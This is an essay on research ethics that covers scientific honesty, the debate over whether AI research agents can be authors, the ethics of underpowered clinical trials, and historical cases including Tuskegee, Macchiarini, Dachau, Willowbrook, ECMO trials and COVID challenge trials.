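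Science depends on most scientists being honest, but it can still work if one of them lies, so this dependence doesn't explain why any particular scientist shouldn't lie.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined teaching chess to a child who loves sweets but doesn't care about the game. The teacher gives the child sweets for playing, and more for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, the child has every reason to cheat if they can get away with it. But the child may one day come to enjoy the analysis, strategic imagination and competition of chess itself. Cheating then makes no sense, because it provides none of these things.

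MacIntyre distinguished internal goods, which people can get only by taking part in an activity and doing it well, from external goods such as money and fame, which they can get in many other ways. He defined a practice as a cooperative activity with internal goods and its own standards of excellence, and he counted physics, chemistry and biology as practices. He thought that no practice could last unless enough of its members were honest, just and courageous. He accepted that vicious people can excel at a practice, but said that they rely on the virtues of others.

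On this account, a physicist who wants to understand the moon has a reason not to fake a measurement, because the fake won't tell her anything about the moon, but a physicist who wants only a prize has no such reason. Brooker's survey partly fits this. Researchers motivated by ego and esteem reported more questionable practices (0.11), and those who wanted to improve the quality and impact of their work reported fewer (−0.11). But his measure of ego and esteem combines the desire for fame with social and political goals, which may be unselfish.

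In his account of scientific virtues, Robert Pennock similarly starts from the purpose of science, which he takes to be discovering truths about nature, and asks what character traits help people achieve it. He puts curiosity and honesty first, followed by traits such as scepticism, perseverance and humility before the evidence. He and Michael O'Rourke have developed this into a way of training scientists through theory, the example of admired scientists, or discussion of the concepts themselves. They worry that the usual training makes ethics look like a set of rules imposed from outside science.

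Both accounts explain why honesty is part of being a good scientist, but neither fully explains what is wrong with fraud. Suppose a researcher invents data for a hypothesis that happens to be true, and nobody ever finds out. Everyone ends up believing something true, but there is still an epistemic loss, because readers think they have two studies when they have one. In the earlier example, they would put the chance that the hypothesis is false at about 0.4%, when it is about 6% based on the real evidence. Even if that loss were tiny, it would seem odd to say that the researcher had only used a poor method, because she also deceived colleagues who relied on her and took credit from people who did the work.

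Plagiarism separates the moral wrong from the failure of scientific method more clearly, since the copied results may be reliable. One scientist interviewed for *How Do Scientists Perceive the Relationship Between Ethics and Science* (Linville, Cairns and colleagues, 2023) thought that leaving out a source does some harm to the person who deserved credit but may do far more to science, because others can't trace and check what the work was based on. That is a good reason to cite sources, but it can't be the only one, because stealing a colleague's result would be unfair even if everyone could easily trace it.

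The rule of honesty seems to have two justifications. Science needs honesty because people can't check everything, and each scientist owes honesty to the people who rely on her, as a witness or an accountant does. Davari Ardakani's comparison with a driver who keeps to the rules of the road captures only the need for rules, but a driver who runs a red light also wrongs the people crossing.

### Honest to colleagues, cruel to patients

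The norms science needs are much narrower than morality. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment to see how the disease would progress. They reported this openly in medical journals, with "untreated syphilis" in the titles. But they told the men that diagnostic spinal taps were a special free treatment.

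The doctors who ran the Tuskegee syphilis study told their colleagues what they were doing and lied to their patients. If honesty were a norm of science only because readers must be able to trust results, the lies to the patients wouldn't violate it. Psychologists often mislead volunteers about the purpose of an experiment, and readers trust the results as long as the paper describes the deception. The Tuskegee study was wrong because it violated ordinary morality, which protects people whether or not anyone learns from them.

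The physicist John Ziman thought that Merton's norms kept ordinary morality out of science, though he still regarded them as the best account of how academic science produces knowledge. In *Why must scientists become more ethically sensitive than they used to be* (1998), he argued that the norm of disinterestedness makes scientists present their work "as if produced by androids or angels", while ethics is always about conflicts between human interests. In his view, the norm allows them only an interest in knowledge, which they often put before the welfare of animals or concern about the dangers of publishing. They had to bring in other moral concerns from politics, religion or private sympathy.

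Merton could reply that disinterestedness doesn't forbid scientists to care. He allowed them all sorts of motives, including concern for humanity, and asked only that science as an institution stop them from corrupting results. A toxicologist can treat her rats gently and still report their tumours accurately. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the norms shut morality out, but Merton would still be conceding Ziman's other point, that a scientist could follow all four norms perfectly without any kindness.

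Ziman thought this had caused so little trouble because academic scientists were supposed to ignore the consequences of their work, and industrial scientists had employers who made decisions about consequences for them. He thought the two kinds of science were merging by the 1990s. Funders asked academics to justify projects by their economic and social effects, and some academics became entrepreneurs, with no managers to pass ethical problems to.

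Bronowski praised scholars for not cheating and not making wild claims, but in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* he called scientists "exceptionally corruptible", because they earned far more in science than they could have in their parents' trades. He was thinking of people who built weapons, and he blamed scientists for letting a minority without conscience take over science.

### What fifteen scientists said

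Linville and colleagues wanted to know whether scientists think of ethics as something outside their work. They interviewed fifteen science professors at a large university in the American Midwest, asking what ethics meant to them and what they would do in hypothetical situations involving consent, suspicious data, authorship and conflicts of interest. They then noted each time someone expressed a value or a goal in the recordings.

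| Kind of value | Number of appeals |
|---|---|
| Epistemic, such as accuracy or reproducibility | 281 |
| Ethical, such as avoiding harm | 226 |
| Rules or law | 40 |
| Practical | 38 |
| Approval of peers or society | 34 |
| Economic | 26 |
| Self-interest | 24 |

The professors mentioned rules 40 times in 669, less often than one would expect if they thought of ethics mainly as a set of outside rules. When they connected ethical and epistemic values, they described the two as supporting each other 14 times and as conflicting 7 times. In one of those conflicts, a scientist wondered how he could do basic research while a million people a year were dying of mosquito-borne diseases.

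When asked what ethics meant, one professor began with "Not falsifying data". Linville and colleagues counted that as an epistemic value which the speaker associated with ethics, but someone could equally well count it as an ethical value. The totals therefore depend partly on whether honesty is classed as ethical or epistemic, which is the question in dispute. The answer is more informative than the totals, because this professor seems to have understood ethics in science as honesty about data.

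The study can't show how common this attitude is. It had fifteen participants, twelve of them men, and all had joined a year-long fellowship about the values of science, some after the organisers invited them. The interviews took place before the fellowship began, so it hadn't changed their views, but people who sign up for such a programme are probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues. The interviewer was a philosophy professor, which may have encouraged thoughtful answers. People who talk more also express more values, so a few talkative professors may account for much of the totals. The 21 links between ethical and epistemic values are too few to support more than tentative conclusions.

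A scientist who rarely mentions rules may still follow them. Wolpe (2006) argues in *Reasons Scientists Avoid Thinking About Ethics* that ethical norms are so embedded in scientific work that people easily take them for granted. A professor who always gets consent forms signed may no longer think of them as ethics.

### Does a scientist have to be answerable?

A dispute about artificial intelligence bears on whether moral responsibility is part of being a scientist. AI research agents are programs that can plan a study, run experiments themselves or through robots, analyse the results and write the paper. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that nobody should list such a program as an author or call it a scientist, however much of the work it does.

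They distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage, but we blame the parent, who had a duty to watch the child. On their account, a moral agent must be able to understand a duty and be motivated by it. They think there isn't enough evidence that current AI systems can do this, though they don't rule it out for later ones. Authors have to answer for a paper if the data turn out to be wrong, so current AI systems can't be authors. Because scientific communities consist of people who share certain values and agree to live by them, these systems can't be scientists either.

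The argument about authorship is stronger than the argument about scientists. Somebody must answer for a paper if a patient is hurt because of it. But a reader can rely on an AI agent's results without trusting its character. If researchers know how often it invents data, they can give its output less weight, as they would the work of a partly dishonest community. Resnik and colleagues recognise this kind of reliance when they compare the programs to a car's fuel pump, which people repair when it fails and don't blame. They also include improving the human condition among scientists' shared aims. A defender of the constraint view could reject that part of the definition, since a chemist who cares only about molecules seems to be a scientist.

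Even the rule that authors must be accountable for their papers fits human practice badly. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems can't answer for a paper, but points out that many human authors can't either. In a large medical trial, one person may understand the statistics and another the patients at one hospital, and often nobody can vouch for the whole. Levy thinks journals could stop requiring accountability, which might allow AI systems to be authors, or enforce it strictly, which would deny many scientists authorship and leave some papers with no authors. They could also ask each author to answer only for their own part. That would exclude current AI systems and change little for humans, but readers of a large trial would still have to trust a result that no single person can vouch for.

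## Is badly designed research unethical?

Scientists can honestly report a study that never had a chance of answering its question. Suppose a doctor tests a treatment on too few patients to tell whether it works, and says so in her paper. She hasn't deceived her colleagues, but her patients took risks and gave up their time, and nobody learned much from it. Many writers on research ethics think this wrongs the patients, even if she treated them kindly.

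### How validity became a moral requirement

In 1969 the Harvard physician David Rutstein held that a badly designed study on human beings is unethical by definition, and that there is no point in asking people to consent to a useless one. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that scientific validity is itself an ethical requirement. A study is valid in this sense if its methods can reliably answer its question.

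*What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), by Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, lists seven requirements for research on people: social or scientific value, validity, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent, and respect for the people who enrol. The requirements appear in the order in which they arise, so validity comes second and informed consent sixth, although Emanuel and colleagues thought most American researchers would name consent as the thing that makes research ethical. A valid study needs a clear aim, accepted methods, enough participants, a plausible plan for analysing the data, and researchers who can carry it out, since careless work can ruin a good design.

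They also distinguished value from validity. Whether a drug prevents strokes is a valuable question even if the proposed trial is too badly designed to answer it, so before rejecting the trial, a reviewer should ask whether a better design could fix it. A flawless trial of something doctors already know is valid but has no value. For the same reason, a comparison of two treatments has to start from what Freedman called clinical equipoise, meaning real disagreement among experts about which is better. If they already agree, the trial would teach them nothing and would give some patients the worse treatment.

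The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, required researchers to follow accepted scientific principles. The 2024 version adds that design and execution must be rigorous, "likely to produce reliable, valid, and valuable knowledge", and must avoid research waste. The medical statisticians White and Barnett welcomed the change in *Appropriate statistical methods are necessary for ethical medical research* (2025). According to the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024), the working group also replaced "subjects" with "participants" throughout, out of respect. The new word implies that people have joined the research, which gives them a particular reason to complain if it could never have succeeded.

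### What the argument proves

*Five questions that need answering when considering the design of clinical trials*, a paper behind British guidance for researchers, calls it "axiomatic that bad science is bad ethics". But the claim is really the conclusion of an argument:

- Research exposes some people to risk or inconvenience mainly for the good of others.
- Only the knowledge that researchers can expect to gain justifies this.
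- A study that can't answer its question offers no such knowledge.
- So nothing justifies exposing people to it.

Emanuel and colleagues argue that badly designed research is unethical because it exploits participants. Participants are a means to knowledge, and researchers whose study can't produce any are merely using them. The second reason they give is that invalid research wastes money and effort that could have gone elsewhere. This reason also applies to a badly designed physics experiment, which has no participants to exploit.

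The argument is weaker when participants know what they are joining. A healthy adult who is told that a study is pointless and joins it for a fee may have no complaint, although its funder does. Rutstein's maxim seems too strong for that case. It fits real trials better, because patients often volunteer to help others and don't realise how little a trial can show.

Another difficulty is that studies can answer their questions to varying degrees. Few teach us nothing, so someone has to decide how much expected knowledge justifies a given risk.

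A defender of the constraint view can accept every step of this argument, even though it may seem to establish the integration view by making a study's quality a moral matter. On her account, statisticians determine whether a trial can answer its question, and ethics forbids doctors to enrol patients in one that can't. The moral rule relies on the statisticians' judgement but doesn't change it.

Scientific judgements can change what ethics permits. Some people hold that doctors should test a new drug only against the standard treatment, because a placebo leaves patients untreated. But if a new antidepressant does as well as an old one, either both worked or neither did in that trial, and a placebo group would help to show which. *Placebo Ethics* therefore calls the choice between rigorous science and ethical protection a false dichotomy. On this view, a scientific need for a placebo is an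 ethical reason to use one, though perhaps not a sufficient reason. It would hardly justify withholding a drug from people who would die without it.

### A trial with too few patients

Suppose that 20% of patients with some disease die under the usual care, and that a new treatment would cut this to 15%. Most doctors would want to know about a treatment that saves one patient in twenty. A hospital recruits 200 patients and randomly assigns half of them to the treatment.

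On average, 20 patients will die under the usual care and 15 on the treatment, but differences of that size often arise by chance. If 20 patients die under the usual care, the result will be significant at the 5% level only if 10 or fewer die on the treatment. So a treatment that really cuts deaths by a quarter has to appear to halve them. The chance of a significant result is about 15%.

Statisticians estimate the number of patients needed in each group with a formula, where *a* and *b* are the two death rates:

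n = 2.8² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power. With death rates of 0.20 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 patients in each group.

| Patients in each group | Chance of detecting the benefit | Margin of error on the difference in death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | ±10.5 percentage points |
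| 400 | 46% | ±5.3 points |
| 900 | 80% | ±3.5 points |

With 100 patients in each group, the most likely outcome is that the doctors find no significant difference and readers wrongly conclude that the treatment doesn't work. If the doctors do find a significant difference, they will probably report about twice the real benefit, because only an exaggerated difference could be statistically significant.

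The number of patients a trial needs also depends on how small a benefit is worth finding. If only a cut in the death rate from 20% to 10% would matter, about 200 patients in each group are enough. If a cut to 17.5% would matter, the trial needs about 3,800 in each group. Deciding what reduction in deaths is too small to look for is partly a moral judgement, though researchers can make it before they see any data.

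A small trial can be large enough if the effect is dramatic. The fialuridine trial had only fifteen patients, but liver failure in seven of them left little doubt that the drug was dangerous.

### The dispute over small trials

The statistician Doug Altman argued in 1980 that a study too small to detect an important effect may be scientifically useless, and that its use of participants is then unethical. Sarah Edwards and her colleagues disagreed in a 1997 article, writing that "imprecise results are better than no results at all", as quoted by CTSpedia, a website on clinical research methods. Later researchers can pool the results of small trials statistically in a meta-analysis. Edwards and her colleagues added that the results must be available to those researchers.

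In the example, nine trials with 100 patients in each group would have a total of 900 in each group. If the trials are similar and all nine report their results, a meta-analysis has about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Only one or two of the nine would be expected to detect it on their own. If journals published only those, a meta-analysis would estimate the benefit at about twice its true size.

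Emanuel and colleagues reject the appeal to pooling, arguing that the ethics of a study can't depend on research that others might do but haven't yet done. Halpern, Karlawish and Berlin (2002), in *The continuing unethical conduct of underpowered clinical trials*, are slightly more permissive and allow underpowered trials in two situations. One is a trial for a rare disease, if the investigators have documented plans to pool their results with those of similar trials in a meta-analysis. The other is the early testing of a drug or device, if the trial is large enough for some defined purpose other than comparing treatments. In both cases, investigators must tell people that taking part may help future patients only indirectly.

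Halpern and colleagues also consider the argument that a small trial can estimate an effect even if it can't test a hypothesis. In the example, the estimate would typically range from about 15 fewer deaths per hundred patients to about 5 more. That range is of very little use to a doctor choosing a treatment, though it does show that the treatment is very unlikely to double the death rate.

Defenders of small trials can also point out that precision has diminishing returns. The first 100 patients in each group reduce the margin of error to 10.5 points, while increasing the groups from 800 to 900 only narrows it from 3.7 points to 3.5. Each patient takes the same risk in a small trial as in a large one, so a small trial yields more knowledge per patient. But this argument depends on knowledge being useful in proportion to its precision. Doctors often change what they prescribe only when the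 evidence becomes clear, so the additional patients who make it clear contribute a great deal.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because both want the results of small trials to be pooled. Halpern and colleagues want researchers to arrange this beforehand, while Edwards and colleagues were willing to rely on it happening later. For a common disease, the stricter rule seems right, since a small hospital could often join a larger trial, and running its own might deprive that trial of patients. For a disease with a few hundred known patients, requiring 900 in each group would make any trial impossible.

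### How much research fails

In *Tolerating bad health research*, Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues (2022) estimated how many trials are bad, using reviews by Cochrane, an international network that gathers and grades trials of particular treatments. They randomly chose up to two recent reviews from each of Cochrane's 53 clinical groups, for a total of 96 reviews covering 1,659 randomised trials. They recorded the reviewers' judgement of each trial's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its methods had distorted the result.

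| Risk of bias | Trials | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,013 (62%) | 222,850 (56%) |
| Unclear | 494 (30%) | 127,290 (32%) |
| Low | 133 (8%) | 47,138 (12%) |

Pirosca and colleagues called the trials at high risk of bias "bad" and estimated that they cost between £726 million and more than £8 billion, depending on the cost per participant. An earlier study they cite estimated that easy changes at the design stage would have improved 42% of such trials in important ways. They want ethics committees to refuse approval to any trial whose team has no statistician and no methods expert.

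Hamilton, Arnold and Lilford (2023), in *Bad research is not all bad*, object that a high risk of bias doesn't make a trial useless. Lilford had also written with Edwards in 1997. Under Cochrane's rule, a single serious fault puts the whole trial at high risk of bias. Two trials of changes to houses to prevent malaria, such as screened doors, received that rating partly because residents knew whether their houses had been changed, which no researcher could have hidden. A trial of antibiotics for 1,199 children with pneumonia received it because the statistician knew which group had received which treatment.

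Hamilton and colleagues' most striking example is a 2017 Cochrane review of new antiviral drugs for hepatitis C. The reviewers rated every trial at high risk of bias and concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject a clinical effect. The drugs cure about 97% of patients, and Hamilton and colleagues doubt that anyone seriously questions whether they work.

These examples show that Pirosca and colleagues' 62% overstates the share of trials that can't answer their questions. They don't show by how much, because Hamilton and colleagues deliberately picked the cases from their own specialities. The rating also misses some bad trials, since a study can have a low risk of bias and still be far too small or address a trivial question.

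More recent reviews of single fields have produced very different figures. *Antibiotic Prophylaxis Strategies and Surgical Site Infections in Colorectal Surgery*, a 2026 review, rated 79 of 105 trials (75%) at high risk of bias in at least one respect. *Efficacy of non-invasive brain stimulation for post-stroke depression*, also from 2026, rated about 35% of its trials at high risk and 47% at low risk.

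The much-quoted estimate that 85% of medical research is wasted comes from Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou, who in 2009 combined rough estimates of the losses at successive stages. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust*, published in 2025, still relies on it. If about half of studies have avoidable design flaws, half of the rest are never published in full, and half of those published are badly reported, only one in eight remains usable. That is a loss of 87.5%, which they rounded down. The calculation assumes that good and bad studies are equally likely to be published and well reported, and it includes waste that could still be undone by publishing the missing results.

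Pirosca and colleagues reach a similar figure, 88%, but only by counting every trial with an unclear risk of bias as wasted. An unclear rating often means that the published report left out a detail the reviewers needed. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a large share of trials have faults their designers could have avoided. This is still a serious problem, because hundreds of thousands of people took part in these trials.

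### The windpipe transplants

In 2008 the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini gave a patient in Barcelona part of a dead donor's windpipe, which he had treated with the patient's own stem cells, and reported a success in *The Lancet*. The following year the Belgian surgeon Pierre Delaere objected in the same journal. Transplanted organs survive because surgeons can reconnect their blood vessels, but a windpipe's vessels are too complex to reconnect directly. Macchiarini had reported that the patient's cells replaced the donor's without any blood supply, and nobody had ever observed cells doing this.

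Sweden's Karolinska Institute hired Paolo Macchiarini in 2010. In 2011 and 2012 he implanted synthetic windpipes coated with stem cells in three patients at its partner hospital. According to Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case*, one died within months, another in January 2014 and the last in March 2017. According to the BBC's *Paolo Macchiarini*, seven of the nine recipients in Sweden and elsewhere had died by September 2016.

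The hospital described its operations as attempts to save the patients' lives and performed them without the ethical review that research requires. An outside inquiry led by Kjell Asplund concluded in 2016 that the operations were research. It found that their scientific basis was weak and that nobody had analysed the risks.

Delaere reported Macchiarini to Karolinska for misconduct in June 2014. In March 2015, the university's Ethics Council found the allegations unfounded on the grounds that Delaere's points were "of a philosophy-of-science kind rather than of a research-ethical kind".

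*Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter* (De Block, Delaere and Hens, 2022), which Delaere wrote with two philosophers, criticises this reply. The council had argued on philosophical grounds that what scientists observe depends partly on their theories, and that medicine couldn't progress if findings never contradicted accepted theory. De Block and colleagues answer that theories may influence how someone reads a scan but don't excuse inventing data. They add that Macchiarini had shared far too little data to overturn what doctors knew about blood supply. Delaere was a party to the dispute, but these arguments hold without relying on his word.

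The council was wrong to think that a question about blood vessels couldn't also be a moral one. Only a chance of helping the patient could justify the operations as treatment, though the knowledge expected from them might have helped justify them as research. A graft that couldn't survive offered the patients nothing, and surgeons could have tested on animals whether it would survive. Delaere's objection therefore undermined both justifications.

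The council's opinion can't have caused the operations in Stockholm, which Macchiarini had finished by 2012, but it did harm later. Karolinska's head cleared him of misconduct in April 2015. In May an outside expert, Bengt Gerdin, upheld separate complaints by four doctors at the hospital, but in August the head cleared Macchiarini of those too. Karolinska then kept him on for another year. Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg (2016), in *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case*, cite his acquittal as one reason the extension was not unreasonable. Karolinska reopened the case only after a television documentary in January 2016 showed patients suffering and dying. *The Lancet* retracted two papers about the Barcelona operation in October 2023, fourteen years after Delaere's letter. In the same month Sweden's Supreme Court let stand Macchiarini's prison sentence of two and a half years for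 aggravated assault on the three Stockholm patients.

A better philosophy might not have been enough. De Block and colleagues mention Macchiarini's reputation and a $50 million donation for regenerative medicine as possible reasons for the council's reluctance. Heckscher and colleagues found that Karolinska never referred any of the complaints to the national review board, although the regulations directed it to.

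The council may also have feared that strict scrutiny would block a breakthrough. The first heart transplants failed too, and a cautious committee might have stopped them. Hens (2022) replies in *Research Ethics all the Way Down* that a heart transplant could work in principle and a synthetic windpipe couldn't. That is easier to say with hindsight, and an ethics committee is poorly placed to decide what is impossible, but it can still ask for evidence. The *New England Journal of Medicine* turned down at least two of Macchiarini's papers, partly because they contained no images of the regrown windpipe. An ethics committee could have asked for the same images before the second operation in Stockholm, if the hospital had consulted one.

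## Do moral rules ever cost us knowledge?

If badly designed research is unethical, one might hope that unethical research is also always bad science. Moral rules would then forbid only studies that would have taught us nothing. People who believe this often cite the experiments that Nazi doctors performed on prisoners.

### The ice tanks at Dachau

In August 1942 doctors at the Dachau concentration camp began putting prisoners into a tank of iced water. The German air force wanted to know how long pilots shot down over the North Sea could survive, and how rescuers should warm them. The physiologist Robert Pozos describes the procedure in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*. The prisoners wore flying gear or nothing, and the water was between about 2 and 12°C. The doctors recorded their temperature and heartbeat, tested their blood, and then tried to revive them with hot baths, blankets, heated sleeping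 bags or massage. Leo Alexander, the US Army doctor who investigated after the war, reported 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. A technician who had worked on the project put the deaths at 80 to 90.

Alexander at first admired the data. According to NOVA, he wrote in 1945 that American rescue services should immediately adopt rapid warming in hot water, but he later judged the results undependable. In *Nazi Science*, the surgeon Robert Berger (1990) found critical shortcomings in the experiments. They had no orderly protocol, the report was inconsistent, and there were signs of falsified data. In *Ethics in scientific communication*, Berger (1994) called the data worthless and argued that scientists had endorsed them for almost 50 years without checking them.

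Pozos disagrees. He points out that two trained scientists worked on the experiments with Sigmund Rascher, the SS doctor usually blamed for them, and that small samples were normal in 1942. The cooling curves of prisoners who survived resembled those of American pilots rescued from cold water. Later experiments on volunteers confirmed that another person's body heat is a poor way to warm someone, and that small amounts of alcohol don't change how fast people cool.

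These matches show that some findings in the falsified Dachau report were true, but it took ethical research to identify them. Pozos also concedes that most of the findings had already appeared in animal studies. He thinks the Germans could have learned most of the rest by cooling air force volunteers by two or three degrees, with no risk of death. So even if Pozos, who defends the data, is right, the Germans would have lost very little knowledge by refusing to commit the crime.

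The experiments may even have misled doctors. Mydske and Thomassen (2020), in *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients*, looked for evidence behind the common warning against actively warming very cold people before they reach hospital. They screened 2,302 articles and judged that none of the eight relevant ones gave acceptable evidence of danger. They suspect the warning comes partly from the Dachau doctors' idea that a continuing fall in body temperature after rescue upsets the heart. But one of Napoleon's surgeons had already given the same warning after the Russian campaign of 1812.

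### The hepatitis studies at Willowbrook

Willowbrook State School in New York was an institution for children with intellectual disabilities where hepatitis was widespread. From 1955 the paediatrician Saul Krugman studied the disease in its residents. According to the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS, 2023), more than 700 children took part. Researchers gave some children already living at the school gamma globulin, antibodies taken from the blood of hepatitis patients, to see how well it protected them. In other studies they deliberately infected newly admitted children. Krugman hoped that a child infected soon after receiving antibodies would have a mild illness and then long-lasting protection.

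The studies produced knowledge that other people used. History of Vaccines' *Vaccine testing and vulnerable human subjects* credits Krugman with establishing that hepatitis A and hepatitis B are different diseases and showing that gamma globulin helps prevent hepatitis. He also heated infectious blood serum to 100°C for a minute, injected it into 14 children and then exposed them to the live virus. Eight of them had some protection. *Hepatitis B vaccines* counts this as the first test of a vaccine against hepatitis B. *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* rates the work lower, because the breakthrough came from the geneticist Baruch Blumberg, who was comparing blood samples from around the world for a different purpose. Krugman's work still contributed something, and his colleagues valued it. He won the Lasker Public Service Award in 1983.

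Krugman argued in 1958 that hepatitis was mild in children, that most newcomers would catch it anyway, that he used only the strain already present in the school, and that the infected children had a special unit with good nursing. He defended the studies again in *The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited* (Krugman, 1986). The argument that newcomers would be infected anyway is weak, because that was true only while the state kept children in those conditions. The claim that the disease was mild was partly wrong, because hepatitis B and C can last for life and cause liver cancer. Cohen (2023) notes in *Dangerous Medicine*, a review of Sydney Halpern's history of American hepatitis experiments, that for most of that period researchers didn't know which viruses they were giving people. The bioethicist Carl Elliott, in a review republished by Bunk, adds that some parents who took infected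 children out of Willowbrook found that ordinary schools regarded the children as a danger to other pupils.

### Is unethical science real science?

The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published Berger's first article, took the position that the Nazi experiments violated human standards so grossly that they were "not to be trusted at all". The quoted words appear in *Nazi science* (1991), a critical letter to the journal. This position gives a reason for doubting the data, since someone willing to freeze prisoners to death is probably willing to lie about it. Pozos reports a suspicion that Rascher falsified data on another project. Cruelty can also distort the data directly. Emaciated prisoners cooled faster than others, so their survival times are a poor guide to those of healthy pilots.

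Both reasons justify suspicion, but somebody still has to check the data. Berger condemned the Dachau experiments because of what he found in the report. Hepatitis researchers checked Krugman's main finding and confirmed it.

Others make decency part of the definition of science, so that no cruel study can be science, whatever it finds. Pozos quotes the physiologist C. R. Honig, who wrote that conditions in a concentration camp "preclude science as we understand it". But the difference between hepatitis A and hepatitis B is still real, and doctors still use it. Under this definition, we would need another word for how Krugman found it, but we still wouldn't know whether the next forbidden study would teach us something.

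The redefinition also lets scientists avoid asking how their own profession came to commit the crimes of Nazi medicine. Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust*, reject the belief that Nazi medicine was mostly pseudoscience. German doctors belonged to international scientific networks, and at least some of the most brutal experiments followed "a recognisable scientific logic".

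A ban on using findings from unethical research would also be a moral rule that could deprive us of knowledge. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues that benefiting from past unethical research is acceptable, and even required, when the benefits are large enough. According to Pozos, some relatives of Dachau prisoners fear that using the data lends support to Nazi ideas, while a small number of survivors think using it is permissible. If Berger is right, we would lose little knowledge by banning the Dachau data. Banning the Willowbrook findings would be absurd, since a doctor can't treat hepatitis B properly while ignoring that it differs from hepatitis A.

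### Patients who never said yes

Lawful research offers better examples of conflict, because decent people have to choose between the rule and the result.

In the early 2000s, a Canadian research network set up a registry of stroke patients to study how well hospitals treated them. Nurses asked each patient, or a relative, for consent, and the network spent about 500,000 Canadian dollars on this over two years. Only 39% of eligible patients enrolled in the first phase and 51% in the second. The registry was misleading because patients who were dying or unconscious, or who went home quickly, were hard to ask. In hospital, 6.9% of enrolled patients died, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't enroll. If half of all patients had enrolled, the true death rate would have been about 14%, twice what the registry showed.

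The researchers could detect the bias only because they knew how many deaths there were among patients who had not agreed to take part. Consent doesn't always distort a sample so badly. A 2009 review by Michelle Kho and colleagues found that people who consent to the use of their records often differ from those who don't, but not in any consistent direction, so researchers can't apply a standard correction.

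The conflict has a reasonable solution for registries. Reading a patient's record poses little risk to her beyond a loss of privacy, so many countries let an ethics committee waive consent if the data are secure. This solution doesn't work for an experimental operation, where a patient's refusal has to stand even if it ruins the sample.

### When the doctor has a favourite

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, but doctors are supposed to choose the treatment they think best. A doctor who has no reason to prefer either treatment avoids this conflict, and in 1974 the legal scholar Charles Fried called that state of mind "equipoise". Few doctors are ever in it, so if a slight hunch disqualified them, hardly anyone could run a trial.

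Benjamin Freedman's clinical equipoise requires disagreement among experts, which is easier to satisfy than a requirement that the doctor herself be undecided. A doctor who prefers one treatment can still enrol patients if she accepts that well-informed colleagues prefer the other. By expert standards, the patient loses nothing by enrolling, because the experts haven't agreed on which treatment is better. But evidence accumulates during the trial and convinces some experts before others.

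Moral concerns limited what doctors learned from trials of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of newborn babies whose lungs have failed. Doctors in Michigan used a design in which each success with a treatment raised the next baby's chance of getting it. Eleven babies received ECMO and lived, and one received the usual care and died. The design protected the babies, but critics said that a single baby in the comparison group proved very little. Doctors in Boston then randomised babies only until four had died in either group. Four of the ten babies who received the usual care died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. If the treatments were equally good, deaths would fall that way by chance about once in 18 times.

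British doctors remained unconvinced and ran a larger trial, published in 1996. Of 93 babies referred for ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 who received the usual care. The result convinced most specialists. If the babies given the usual care had died at the same rate as those referred for ECMO, about 24 more of them would have lived.

Clinical equipoise permitted the British trial because British experts disagreed about the treatment. Someone already persuaded by the Boston results would still have seen the trial as giving some babies an inferior treatment. The earlier designs protected a larger share of their babies than the British design did, but left more doubt. No design could have removed this conflict entirely, because the evidence that ECMO worked consisted partly of deaths among babies who didn't get it.

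### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a germ, often after giving some of them an experimental vaccine. According to *Back to WHAT* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020), such trials normally need only 10 to 50 people. An ordinary vaccine trial needs many more because it has to wait for people to catch the disease in daily life, and most don't. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in their COVID-19 trial and based their main result on 170 cases.

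Early in the pandemic, several philosophers and scientists argued for challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected, to speed up the search for a vaccine. They said that the risk to healthy young adults was low, that some volunteers would probably catch the virus anyway, and that volunteers would get excellent care during a trial. Solbakk and colleagues opposed the trials. Nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, so they doubted that volunteers could give properly informed consent. They also argued that there was no reliable cure, that payment might attract people who had lost their jobs, and that results from the young might not apply to the old, who were most at risk.

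The first COVID-19 challenge trial began in London in March 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. Researchers put a tiny dose of the original virus into the noses of 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29 with no known infection or vaccination. Two already had antibodies, and 18 of the other 34 became infected. Sixteen of the 18 had mild or moderate symptoms. Many lost some of their sense of smell, and a few were still recovering it months later, but nobody became seriously ill. The amount of virus peaked about five days after exposure, and rapid tests were good at detecting people who carried live virus. Ordinary studies could hardly have tracked the early course of infection so precisely, because people rarely know when they were infected.

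Researchers in Oxford then tried to reinfect 36 people who had already had COVID-19. Even at 10,000 times the London dose, none developed a sustained infection. This was informative about immunity but a problem for the method, since a challenge trial can't compare vaccines if the virus doesn't infect the volunteers.

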